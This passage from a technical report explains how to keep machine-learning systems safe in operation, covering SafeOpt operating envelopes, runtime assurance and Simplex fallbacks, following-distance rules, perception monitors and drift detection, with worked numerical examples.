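ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

3. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might prove to be the best, and those where a good result might allow further expansion.
4. It tests whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and starts again.

To see the expansion rule at work, take a shuttle with a safety operator on board. A junction crossing succeeds if the operator doesn't have to take over, and the city requires a success rate of at least 0.90. At 20 kilometres an hour, tests give a lower bound of 0.95. Engineers assume that the success rate falls by at most 0.01 for each extra kilometre an hour. The shuttle may therefore go faster by

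(0.95 − 0.90) / 0.01 = 5

so the envelope grows to 25 kilometres an hour.

The clean-run calculation for rare failures gives a lower bound of 0.95 on the success rate, at 95% confidence, after 59 crossings without a takeover. Staying at 20 kilometres an hour for 299 such crossings would raise the bound to 0.99, which permits 29 kilometres an hour. It would be more efficient to increase the speed after every 59 crossings. Five batches, at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 kilometres an hour, take 295 crossings and extend the envelope to 45 kilometres an hour if there are no takeovers.

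Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of five is wrong could approach 25%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator needs 99% confidence at each step, which takes 90 clean crossings per step instead of 59, or 450 across all five. SafeOpt addresses this by requiring bounds that hold for all settings and rounds together.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every setting SafeOpt tries will perform at or above the threshold. After enough rounds, it will also find a setting almost as good as the best one it could safely reach.

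SafeOpt is limited to settings it can safely reach. If the shuttle did well up to 30 kilometres an hour, badly at 35 and well again at 40, SafeOpt would never get to 40, because it can't cross the gap.

"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, since the threshold applies to average performance at a setting. A success rate of 0.90 allows one crossing in ten to fail. The city can accept this as long as a failure means an operator takes the controls, but not if it means the shuttle hits someone.

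The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe and that *L* is an upper limit on the slope. It also assumes that the random errors in the measurements average zero and stay within a known range, and that the user knows an upper bound on the norm, which roughly measures how complicated the performance curve can be. Finally, it assumes that the curve stays the same throughout the search, so it would not cover a shuttle whose cameras wore out during that time.

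### How the guarantee can fail

If the success rate at 20 kilometres an hour is exactly 0.95 and falls by 0.02 for each additional kilometre an hour, twice the assumed limit, it will be 0.85 at 25. The operator would soon notice, because 59 crossings at that success rate would lead to roughly nine takeovers. But by then the shuttle would have been running below its acceptance criterion, which the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

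Smaller steps are of limited help because they make an error in the assumed slope harder to detect. At 22 kilometres an hour the true success rate would be 0.91, still acceptable, while the assumed slope implies at least 0.93. The operator would need about 1,100 crossings to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A more cautious assumed slope of 0.02 would have limited the first step to 2.5 kilometres an hour, but would have slowed expansion unnecessarily if the true slope was 0.01.

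The operator can't easily estimate the slope by experiment either, because this requires trying different settings, which must already be safe (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*). The limit has to come from another source, such as physics or closed-track trials with dummies.

Even with a correct slope limit, SafeOpt can try unsafe settings if its confidence bounds are too narrow. The bounds are some number of standard deviations either side of the model's estimate. The number that theory requires can be so large that the safe set never grows, and every practical version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues knew of had used a rule of thumb instead, such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial curve, with the number set at 2 and a valid slope limit 10% above the curve's steepest slope. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting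 in 2,862 of the runs.

A failure rate of 29% is possible because SafeOpt needs its bounds to hold along the whole curve in every round, while the coverage of about 95% often quoted for an interval of two standard deviations applies to a single point. In a separate test on 100 artificial curves, the true curve went outside the bounds in 27% of cases on average, with enormous variation between curves. The rules of thumb have worked in some real applications, as Fiedler and colleagues note, but without the guarantee.

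Fiedler and colleagues offer two fixes. The first uses a newer formula whose bounds are valid and narrow enough to use, but it still requires knowing the norm. The second, LoSBO, ensures safety without knowing the norm but relies even more on the slope limit. They prefer to assume a slope limit because an engineer can understand what it means for performance to change by no more than 0.01 per kilometre an hour.

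By contrast, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modifies SafeOpt to work without a stated slope limit, and the method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also relies on the Gaussian process alone. Both methods still assume that similar settings perform similarly, but they build this assumption into the configuration of the statistical model, where a regulator may find it harder to question.

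*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several limits at once, so the shuttle could have one limit for takeovers and another for hard braking. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in all directions, including those already known to be useless. On a route with a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour, testing at 45 would expose people to risk with no benefit.

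SafeOpt is easiest to apply to things the operator can choose, such as speed. Operators cannot choose how hard it rains, and the rain may get heavier during a trip. The algorithm also works through a finite list of settings, which becomes unmanageable when many conditions vary together. Its main value for safety management may be its expansion rule, which requires the operator to write down how fast performance could fall.

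### What if the list omits the condition that matters?

All these methods measure distance along the conditions that somebody listed. Suppose that low sun, which nobody listed, cuts the shuttle's success rate from 0.97 to 0.57. In summer it affects 5% of crossings, and the overall rate is

(0.95 × 0.97) + (0.05 × 0.57) = 0.95

In winter it affects 20%, and the rate falls to 0.89, which no longer meets the criterion of 0.90. The shuttle is still travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, so its operating point hasn't changed by SafeOpt's measure.

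This objection is serious because any condition the table doesn't list counts as permitted. In the DLR method, as in the international standard for cars on which it draws, developers assume that unlisted conditions don't affect the system. Werner and colleagues say that developers must then validate these assumptions, which is hard for a condition that nobody has thought of.

One reply is to make better lists of conditions. The DLR method has developers work through the surroundings layer by layer, then consult standards, experts and existing datasets. This finds more conditions. Werner and colleagues list 16 for the networks that give horizontal advice, while an earlier research project on the same kind of system listed six. The earlier list didn't mention the type of aircraft, so it would have allowed helicopters. It also left out how sharply the aircraft could turn, which can change the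 best advice. But a longer list isn't necessarily complete, and the 16 conditions include a pilot who reacts instantly. Comparing the number of conditions also doesn't show that the longer list led to safer advice.

Another approach is to record much more data than the table requires. If the operator logs the time and direction of travel for every crossing, an analyst can work out the position of the sun afterwards. In summer, low sun would account for 5% of crossings but 43% of takeovers, a pattern that would stand out after a few hundred crossings. The operator could then add low sun to the table before winter. This approach works for conditions that recur often and cause failures mild enough to tolerate while they are being counted.

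The city can also limit the shuttle to one route and one season. Each route has its own junctions, trees, road markings and driving habits, and tests on that route include their effects whether or not anyone has listed them. This is a good reason to define early envelopes by place and date, as the maritime code's provisional certificates do, and to treat a new town as a new envelope even if its table looks identical. Limiting the route and season gives less protection against events that are rare everywhere.

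On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but struck her too. The taxi stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Limits on weather and speed don't address a person trapped under the car, and some of her injuries came from a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Under the maritime code, designers should provide more than one fallback state where the risk warrants it.

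## How can a system be held within limits when its own outputs cannot be trusted?

An operating envelope restricts where and when a system may run, but within it the learned software still controls every movement. Engineers can add a simpler, trusted component that takes over when the vehicle gets too close to a dangerous state. This arrangement is called runtime assurance, and it has saved a pilot's life.

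In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run time assurance. The rescue didn't depend on why the aircraft was diving, so the same design could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

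### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify does the work, and a simple, verified controller stands by. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, described this in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards organisation ASTM published a version for drones in 2017 and rewrote it in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021). The standard has five parts, which correspond to the F-16 as follows:

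| Part | Job | In the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the system in normal operation, without having passed the usual verification | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use them | Checks on position, speed and terrain data |
| Safety monitor | Compares the state of the system with a trigger and selects who has control | Prediction of a collision with the ground |
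| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source only | Transfer of control from the pilot |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state or returns it to one | Roll level and pull up |

The four trusted parts must meet the standard of verification that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, the monitor, switch and recovery function for a learned autopilot need the highest level of verification if a mistake by the autopilot could destroy the aircraft. The trusted parts can meet this standard because they are simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

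The monitors and recovery functions must also cover everything the complex function does. Nagarajan and colleagues describe checking, at each of the complex function's intended operating points, whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour and a recovery function could keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation at that point.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

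Hobbs and colleagues distinguish permitted states, which currently break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can prevent any later violation. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour is in a permitted state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable.

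Suppose a cargo drone must not cross a line into a populated area. It is flying towards the line at 20 metres a second, and its fallback can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres

At 30 metres from the line, the drone is still in permitted airspace but will certainly leave it.

The monitor must switch more than 50 metres from the line, because detecting the problem takes time. Designers following the 2017 edition of the standard would add up the delays in processing the sensor data, in deciding and switching, and in starting the recovery. If these take 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake. Allowing 5 metres more for errors in its measured position puts the trigger 65 metres from the line. In the 2021 edition, the line itself would be a "predefined bound", and crossing it would count as a failure of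 the whole runtime assurance system, whereas crossing the trigger only starts a recovery.

A bigger buffer would cause more needless recoveries, and the 2017 edition warned that these undermine users' confidence. If the monitor gave control back as soon as the drone was 66 metres from the line, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently. The paper's version can return control to a neural network, and retrains the network after it has produced a potentially unsafe command.

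For the drone, engineers can find the recoverable states with one line of arithmetic. For a vehicle with many interacting motions, they can calculate a safe region in advance, but the methods scale badly and may give a region much smaller than the true one. Or the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery manoeuvre and check that it ends in a state the vehicle can stay in, such as a standstill or a holding circle. This is usually easier, but the predictions get less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

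Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues go further in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), using such checks instead of proving in advance that the fallback is safe. In their simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that finding the recoverable region remains the main constraint on safe switching.

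### What the operator no longer needs to know

Runtime assurance limits the vehicle's state, such as its height, speed or distance from an obstacle, so designers don't need to know the limits of the model's own performance. The drone's designer can't say in which winds or at which sites its learned navigation fails, but the drone will stay out of the populated area if the trigger, the position data and the brakes work.

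The designer still needs to know the edge of the recoverable region. That boundary depends on mass, braking and delay, which engineers have a theory for and can test, and it doesn't move when the software changes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex controller doesn't make the safety proof harder, and that a new version doesn't require a new proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to controllers built on foundation models, the very large models behind current AI systems.

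The protection covers only hazards that somebody has written as limits. A geofence won't stop the drone from hitting a crane inside the permitted area.

### The minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, defined such limits for road traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting with the rule that a car must not hit another from behind.

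The worst case they consider is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, because its software is not trusted. It then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* the speed of the front car, ρ the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the assured braking of the rear car and *B* the hardest braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

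Let both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, assured braking of 4 behind and maximum braking of 8 ahead. The rear car could reach 21.5 metres a second before it brakes, so

d = 10 + 0.4 + 21.5²/8 − 20²/16

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

If the rear car is assured of braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls from 57.8 metres to 38.5, and the minimum gap falls to 23.9 metres. When the gap drops below the minimum, the car has half a second to respond, and must then brake at the assured rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same rule.

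Suppose a manufacturer assumes that its car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but on a wet road it manages only 4. The car is following at 23.9 metres when the car in front makes an emergency stop, and everything else goes according to the model. The proof is still correct, but its braking assumption is false for this car, which will hit the stationary one at about 12 metres a second, or 45 kilometres an hour.

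The maximum braking assumed for the front car is partly a policy choice. Raising it from 8 to 10 adds 5 metres to the gap. Assuming that the car could stop dead would add 25 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulation to set reasonable values. Someone would then have to decide how rare harder braking must be before cars may ignore it, and that threshold would be a form of acceptance criterion.

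### When the monitor can't trust its own picture of the road

A following-distance monitor also needs the correct distance. If the true gap is 35 metres and the cameras report 50, the monitor will leave the software in control. Safety monitors traditionally assume that such estimates are correct, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024). *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explicitly assumes that its monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) allows for perception errors by acting on the riskiest situation consistent with the perception software's output, but its guarantee holds only if the errors stay within stated bounds.

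A separate radar or laser can measure the distance to an object without any learned component, but it is less useful for identifying the object. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would hardly be usable. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, likewise see the limited performance of trusted monitors as a major bottleneck. They derive conditions under which a monitor may use the learned component's outputs without losing its safety guarantee. Designs of this kind normally forbid monitors from using those outputs.

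### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Where no independent measurement exists, engineers can try to judge the learned component itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three such monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain.
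- A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of detail and number of edges with the training images.
- A model-behaviour monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced when it found runways correctly.

A model can handle an image unlike any it trained on and still fail on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues show both by degrading their test images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the model was still right on 71% of images, but the detector of unfamiliar inputs rejected 94% of those correct answers. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the detector missed 85% of the errors. Presumably, fog greatly changes an image's overall brightness and detail but leaves the runway visible, while this blur distorts the runway's outline without making the image's overall statistics unusual.

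Results are similar for robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether detectors of unfamiliar data could predict failures in robots run by a learned model. Five detectors had balanced accuracies of 0.54 to 0.70 in one set of tests, where guessing would score 0.5. One of them reached 0.78 on kitchen tasks that it had seen before.

The choice of test can hide this problem. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors of brightness and blur for a model that inspects welds at Renault. An independent laboratory tested the monitors on 11,000 images and found that they caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded ones, with many false alarms. The test measured how well the monitors recognise poor images, not how many faulty welds the model would pass in good images.

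*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) addresses wrong answers more directly. The researchers add haze and blur to pictures of road signs, measure how accurate the sign reader is at each level, and train a second network to recognise those levels. In their example, the car drives normally when the expected accuracy is above 70%, slows down between 70% and 40%, and hands over control or stops below 40%. Someone must choose these thresholds beforehand. The monitor is also a neural network, so it is hard to verify too, and it learns only about the kinds of damage its designers thought to simulate.

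### What a monitor gains and what it costs

A monitor that rejected every image would catch every error and make the system useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures:

- *Safety gain* is the improvement in safety that the monitor brings.
- *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model.
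- *Availability cost* is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

In the simplest version every error counts equally, and the measures become shares of all the inputs. Dario and colleagues used this version on 2,212 ordinary, undegraded images of runways that the model had not seen in training. The model was wrong on 20.2% of them. With all three monitors running, the results per 1,000 images were:

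| | Monitors reject | Monitors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 97 (safety gain) | 105 (residual hazard) |
| Model right | 311 (availability cost) | 487 |

The monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82 errors. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted, hardly better than its original error rate of 20.2%.

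The model-behaviour monitor caught more errors for each image it rejected. On its own it rejected 106 images per 1,000 and caught 40 errors, about twice as many as random rejection would catch. The other two did little better than chance on these images, although this is a slightly unfair test of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to reject landings outside the domain whether or not the model can handle them. The model was also small, and a detection counted as wrong if its outline of the runway was moderately inaccurate. A better model would make fewer errors, but the monitors would then have to detect rarer errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

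Scoring a monitor image by image can also make it look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car from between parked vehicles, with faults such as smoke or sun glare added to the camera images. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors and reduced availability by only 6.5% when scored by image. When scored by what happened on the road, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. The car braked to a halt whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and the run then ended, so a single false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed.

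False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone choosing an emergency landing site, where a monitor that rejects a good site may leave the drone with only worse ones. Pressure to avoid false alarms can weaken a safeguard too, as it did with Uber's emergency braking in Tempe.

Errors in single images may matter less than these figures suggest. Kaakai and Raffi argue that one wrong prediction rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are the greater concern. A monitor could wait for several suspicious images in a row, which would reduce false alarms but leave less time for recovery.

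### Does the learning system still need to be safe?

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that researchers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. They say that with the right architecture, even an AI that keeps learning in service need not be safety-critical. The rest of the system treats the AI as a black box, so changes inside it hardly matter.

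The preferred case is a plant that already has an independent safety function, such as the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator adds a learning controller, keeps the existing controller as a backup, and installs a monitor that switches between them. The trip system still ensures safety, so a mistake by the learning controller should interrupt operation rather than cause an accident. The operator must show that the new parts can't interfere with the trip system.

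This is a strong argument, but the number of times the learning controller calls on the safety function still matters. Suppose the trip system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the old controller causes one demand a year, an accident will happen about once in 10,000 years. If a learning controller causes one a week, the same trip system will allow an accident about once in 192 years. The monitor and the old controller are there to prevent most of these demands, and operators should count how many occur. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that runtime assurance isn't a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

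If the plant has no independent safety function, the old controller must also keep the plant safe. Winther and Fredriksen then require proof that the monitor will switch to it in time, that the old controller can avoid an unsafe state once it takes over, and that neither the monitor nor the AI can make it fail. A good record in normal operation would not be enough, because the old controller would now take over only when something was already going wrong. They consider the design workable in many situations, depending on how quickly the process can change state.

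An artificial pancreas, one of Phan and colleagues' test cases, suits this approach fairly well. A sensor measures blood glucose, the level takes minutes to change, and a simple dosing rule can take over from the neural network.

Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could avoid relying on AI for safety too, with a cable under the road to mark the lane and simple rules based on radar or laser to prevent collisions. The cable would limit these cars to roads that have one. The collision rules are more practical, and Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash with its own braking system give them some support. But a rule to brake for an obstacle ahead doesn't cover a child on the pavement who is about to run out, or a traffic light that the camera has misread. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that designers are then "stuck"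 if they can't establish enough confidence in it.

Diagnosis is different because a hospital has no simple way to tell when to use its trusted fallback, a radiologist. When the hospital's program wrongly clears a scan, no measurement crosses a limit, and the patient looks the same as everyone else. Suppose the program clears 20,000 scans a year, 40 of them wrongly, and a monitor performs as well as the three runway monitors did together. It will send about 7,800 scans to the radiologists, who will find 19 of the 40 mistakes if they read every scan correctly. If they read the same number chosen at random, they will find about 16.

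## How can drift be detected when true outcomes arrive late or never?

Radiologists who reread a scan that the hospital's program has cleared learn within minutes whether the program was right. If nobody rereads it, the hospital may find out months later, when the patient returns with symptoms, or never. This makes environment drift hard to notice. A runtime monitor that checks one scan at a time may accept nearly all of them while the program's error rate doubles. To detect drift, the hospital has to compare large groups of scans, and the comparisons it can make depend on how many of the scans it has true answers for.

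### Inputs, answers and performance

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes between changes that people often group together as drift. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right outputs. *Performance decay* is a gradual decline in how well the model does its job.

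Suppose the program reads 1,000 scans a month, 800 of them plain and 200 cloudy. It clears every plain scan and reports disease on every cloudy one. The disease is present in 1% of patients with plain scans, so the program misses 8 cases. It is present in 94% of those with cloudy scans, so the program also gives 12 false alarms. Here are five possibilities for the following month:

| Event | Scans | Patients with the disease | Errors (missed + false alarms) |
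|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 800 plain, 200 cloudy | 1% of plain, 94% of cloudy | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| A new scanner makes every image brighter, without affecting the program's answers | Brighter, same mix | Same | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| The hospital takes on older patients, who have more cloudy scans | 400 plain, 600 cloudy | Same | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| A new variant of the disease spreads | Same | 1.5% of plain, 96% of cloudy | 12 + 8 = 20 |
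| A variant spreads that often leaves scans plain | Same | 3.5% of plain, 94% of cloudy | 28 + 12 = 40 |

An alarm on the inputs would go off for the new scanner, which does no harm, and for the older patients, but not for either variant. An alarm on the total number of errors would not go off for the first variant, even though 50% more patients now go home with an undiagnosed disease. The hospital would have to count missed cases separately from false positives to detect that increase.

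A frozen program's error rate can rise only if the mix of inputs changes or the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. A monitor that tracks only one of these can miss a rise caused by the other. According to Naveed and colleagues, teams without correct answers often use changes in the inputs as a stand-in for changes in performance.

### Counting errors when the answers arrive

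A hospital that does get true answers can plot its errors on a control chart, which works like the airline's trigger for unstabilised approaches. Take a smaller department with 200 cases a month and a baseline error rate of 2%. It expects 4 errors a month, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 1.98

Control charts commonly use a limit three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 4 + (3 × 1.98), or 9.9. The department therefore investigates any month with 10 or more errors. If nothing changes, such a month occurs by chance about once in 11 years.

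Now suppose the error rate doubles to 4%. The expected number of errors is then 8 a month, which is still below the trigger. The chance of 10 or more is about 28% in any month, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.28, or about three and a half months. The chance of no alarm in the first six months is 14%.

The control chart ignores everything before the current month. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. Each month the department adds its errors to a running score and subtracts 6, which is halfway between the 4 errors it expects and the 8 it fears. The score can't fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 5. Three months with 7, 9 and 8 errors would give:

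0 + 7 − 6 = 1

1 + 9 − 6 = 4

4 + 8 − 6 = 6

The CUSUM sounds in the third month, although no single month reached 10. Over the long run the two methods compare as follows:

| | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms at 2% | 11 years | 16 years |
| Average wait if the error rate rises to 3% | 12.4 months | 9.5 months |
| Average wait if it rises to 4% | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |

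The CUSUM is slightly better on every row. The main obstacle is that 200 cases contain few errors, which no method of adding them up can change. A department with 2,000 cases a month would have a three-sigma trigger of 59 errors and a 99% chance of an alarm in the first month after its error rate doubled.

Late outcomes delay detection further. If the small department learns the true outcome two months after each case, the CUSUM takes about five months on average to detect a doubling of the error rate. By then the program has made about 20 more errors than it would have at the baseline rate.

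### Alarms that ignore harmless change

If a department runs an ordinary statistical test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, assuming the tests are independent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. The test also ignores any change that leaves performance within a stated tolerance.

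The method uses two bounds. One is an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment, calculated from a set of test cases with known answers. The other is a lower bound on the error rate in use, which the method updates as true answers arrive. The alarm sounds when

lower bound in use > upper bound before deployment + tolerance

Suppose the program's error rate was 2% in tests, with an upper bound of 3%, and the hospital tolerates a rise of two percentage points. The alarm sounds once the evidence shows an error rate above 5%, which is the upper bound plus the tolerated rise. Choosing the tolerance amounts to setting an acceptance criterion, which the hospital can't derive from statistics. The method also works with a fixed limit on the error rate, if the hospital has one.

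Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with zigzags. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, only the sideways shift consistently set off the alarm. The shifted digits are probably the easiest of the three for a person to read, so someone inspecting the images would have worried more about the blur and zigzags.

Where conditions may drift gradually, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If the program's error rate is 2% for two years and then jumps to 8%, the average won't pass 5% for another two years. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and responding to the first alarm from any of them. If a new test starts each month and each has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average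 time to a false alarm is at least 100 months.

Later methods often treat the test as a series of bets, an approach that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply to deployed models. Suppose the limit is a 4% error rate, and the hospital starts with an imaginary £1. Each error doubles its money, and each correct answer costs it 1/24 of what it has. At exactly 4% the bet is fair:

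(0.04 × 2) + (0.96 × 23/24) = 1

If the error rate is 4% or less, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching it is good evidence that the program has broken the limit. Getting there takes roughly 200 cases at an error rate of 8% and roughly 2,000 at 6%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay shrinks as the change becomes more harmful. A small breach of the limit can therefore last a long time before anyone can be sure of it.

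### Making a few true answers go further

Expert diagnoses are expensive, but a second program can supply guesses cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine many guesses with a few true answers in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose the hospital's program disagrees with the second program on 5% of 3,000 scans. Experts diagnose 200 other scans and find that the hospital's program is wrong on 4% of them, but it disagrees with the second program on 6%. Disagreement therefore overstates the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 3,000 scans is 5% − 2% = 3%.

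The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second program is poor. A good second program makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can come sooner. The experts must choose their scans at random, since a correction based on easy cases would not apply to hard ones.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received. Each step provided one true answer and 15 unlabelled images. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true answers raised one at about step 800. A third method, which used no true answers, raised no alarm during the test.

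That shortens the delay from 200 steps to 160. In a test on a language model answering questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. The image experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many hospitals would find too high. A stricter setting would lengthen the delay.

### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

A hospital can compare today's inputs with those used in training even when it has no true answers. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) explains SafeML, a group of methods for doing this. Before deployment, SafeML records how the values of each feature are distributed within each class. In use, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by the class the model predicted, and measures how far their distributions are from the recorded ones. If the distance is too great, the system can ask for more data or hand over to a person.

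SafeML offers several measures of distance. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares the share of scans at or below each brightness in training with the share in use, and takes the largest gap. If 50% of the training scans have a brightness of 100 or less, 62% of this month's scans do, and no other brightness gives a larger gap, the distance is 0.12.

It is hard to decide whether 0.12 is too much. A standard significance test sets the threshold at about 1.36/√n for a batch of n scans and a very large training set, which gives 0.19 for 50 scans and 0.019 for 5,000. The same difference in brightness would pass in the small batch and raise an alarm in the large one, even though the program is equally accurate on both.

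SafeML's earlier papers left the batch size and the threshold to the user. Farhad and colleagues propose setting the batch size by calculating how many samples are needed to detect a difference of a given size, and taking the starting threshold from the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the model got wrong. On German traffic signs, however, their network was 99.73% accurate and made too few mistakes to set a threshold. They had to treat one class of sign as outside the network's scope, which cut its accuracy to 97.5%. Other developers would have the same problem, since more accurate models make fewer mistakes from which to set a threshold. Drift may also cause mistakes unlike any in the tests.

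*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated convoy of automated vehicles. The system treats its reading of a road sign as unreliable if a test on any of the image's three colour channels gives a p-value of 0.01 or less, and then falls back to simpler cruise control. If the p-values are accurate, between 1% and 3% of ordinary signs will trigger the fallback. The 0.01 threshold is a statistical convention and is not based on the number of misread signs that would be dangerous.

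### Does a change in the inputs predict harm?

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this on two models that read chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal values, which its last layer combines into scores for each disease. Many changes to the internal values cancel out in the last layer. Badea and colleagues made six such changes, none of which affected any of the models' answers. A monitor of the internal values flagged all six changes, while a monitor of the disease scores flagged none.

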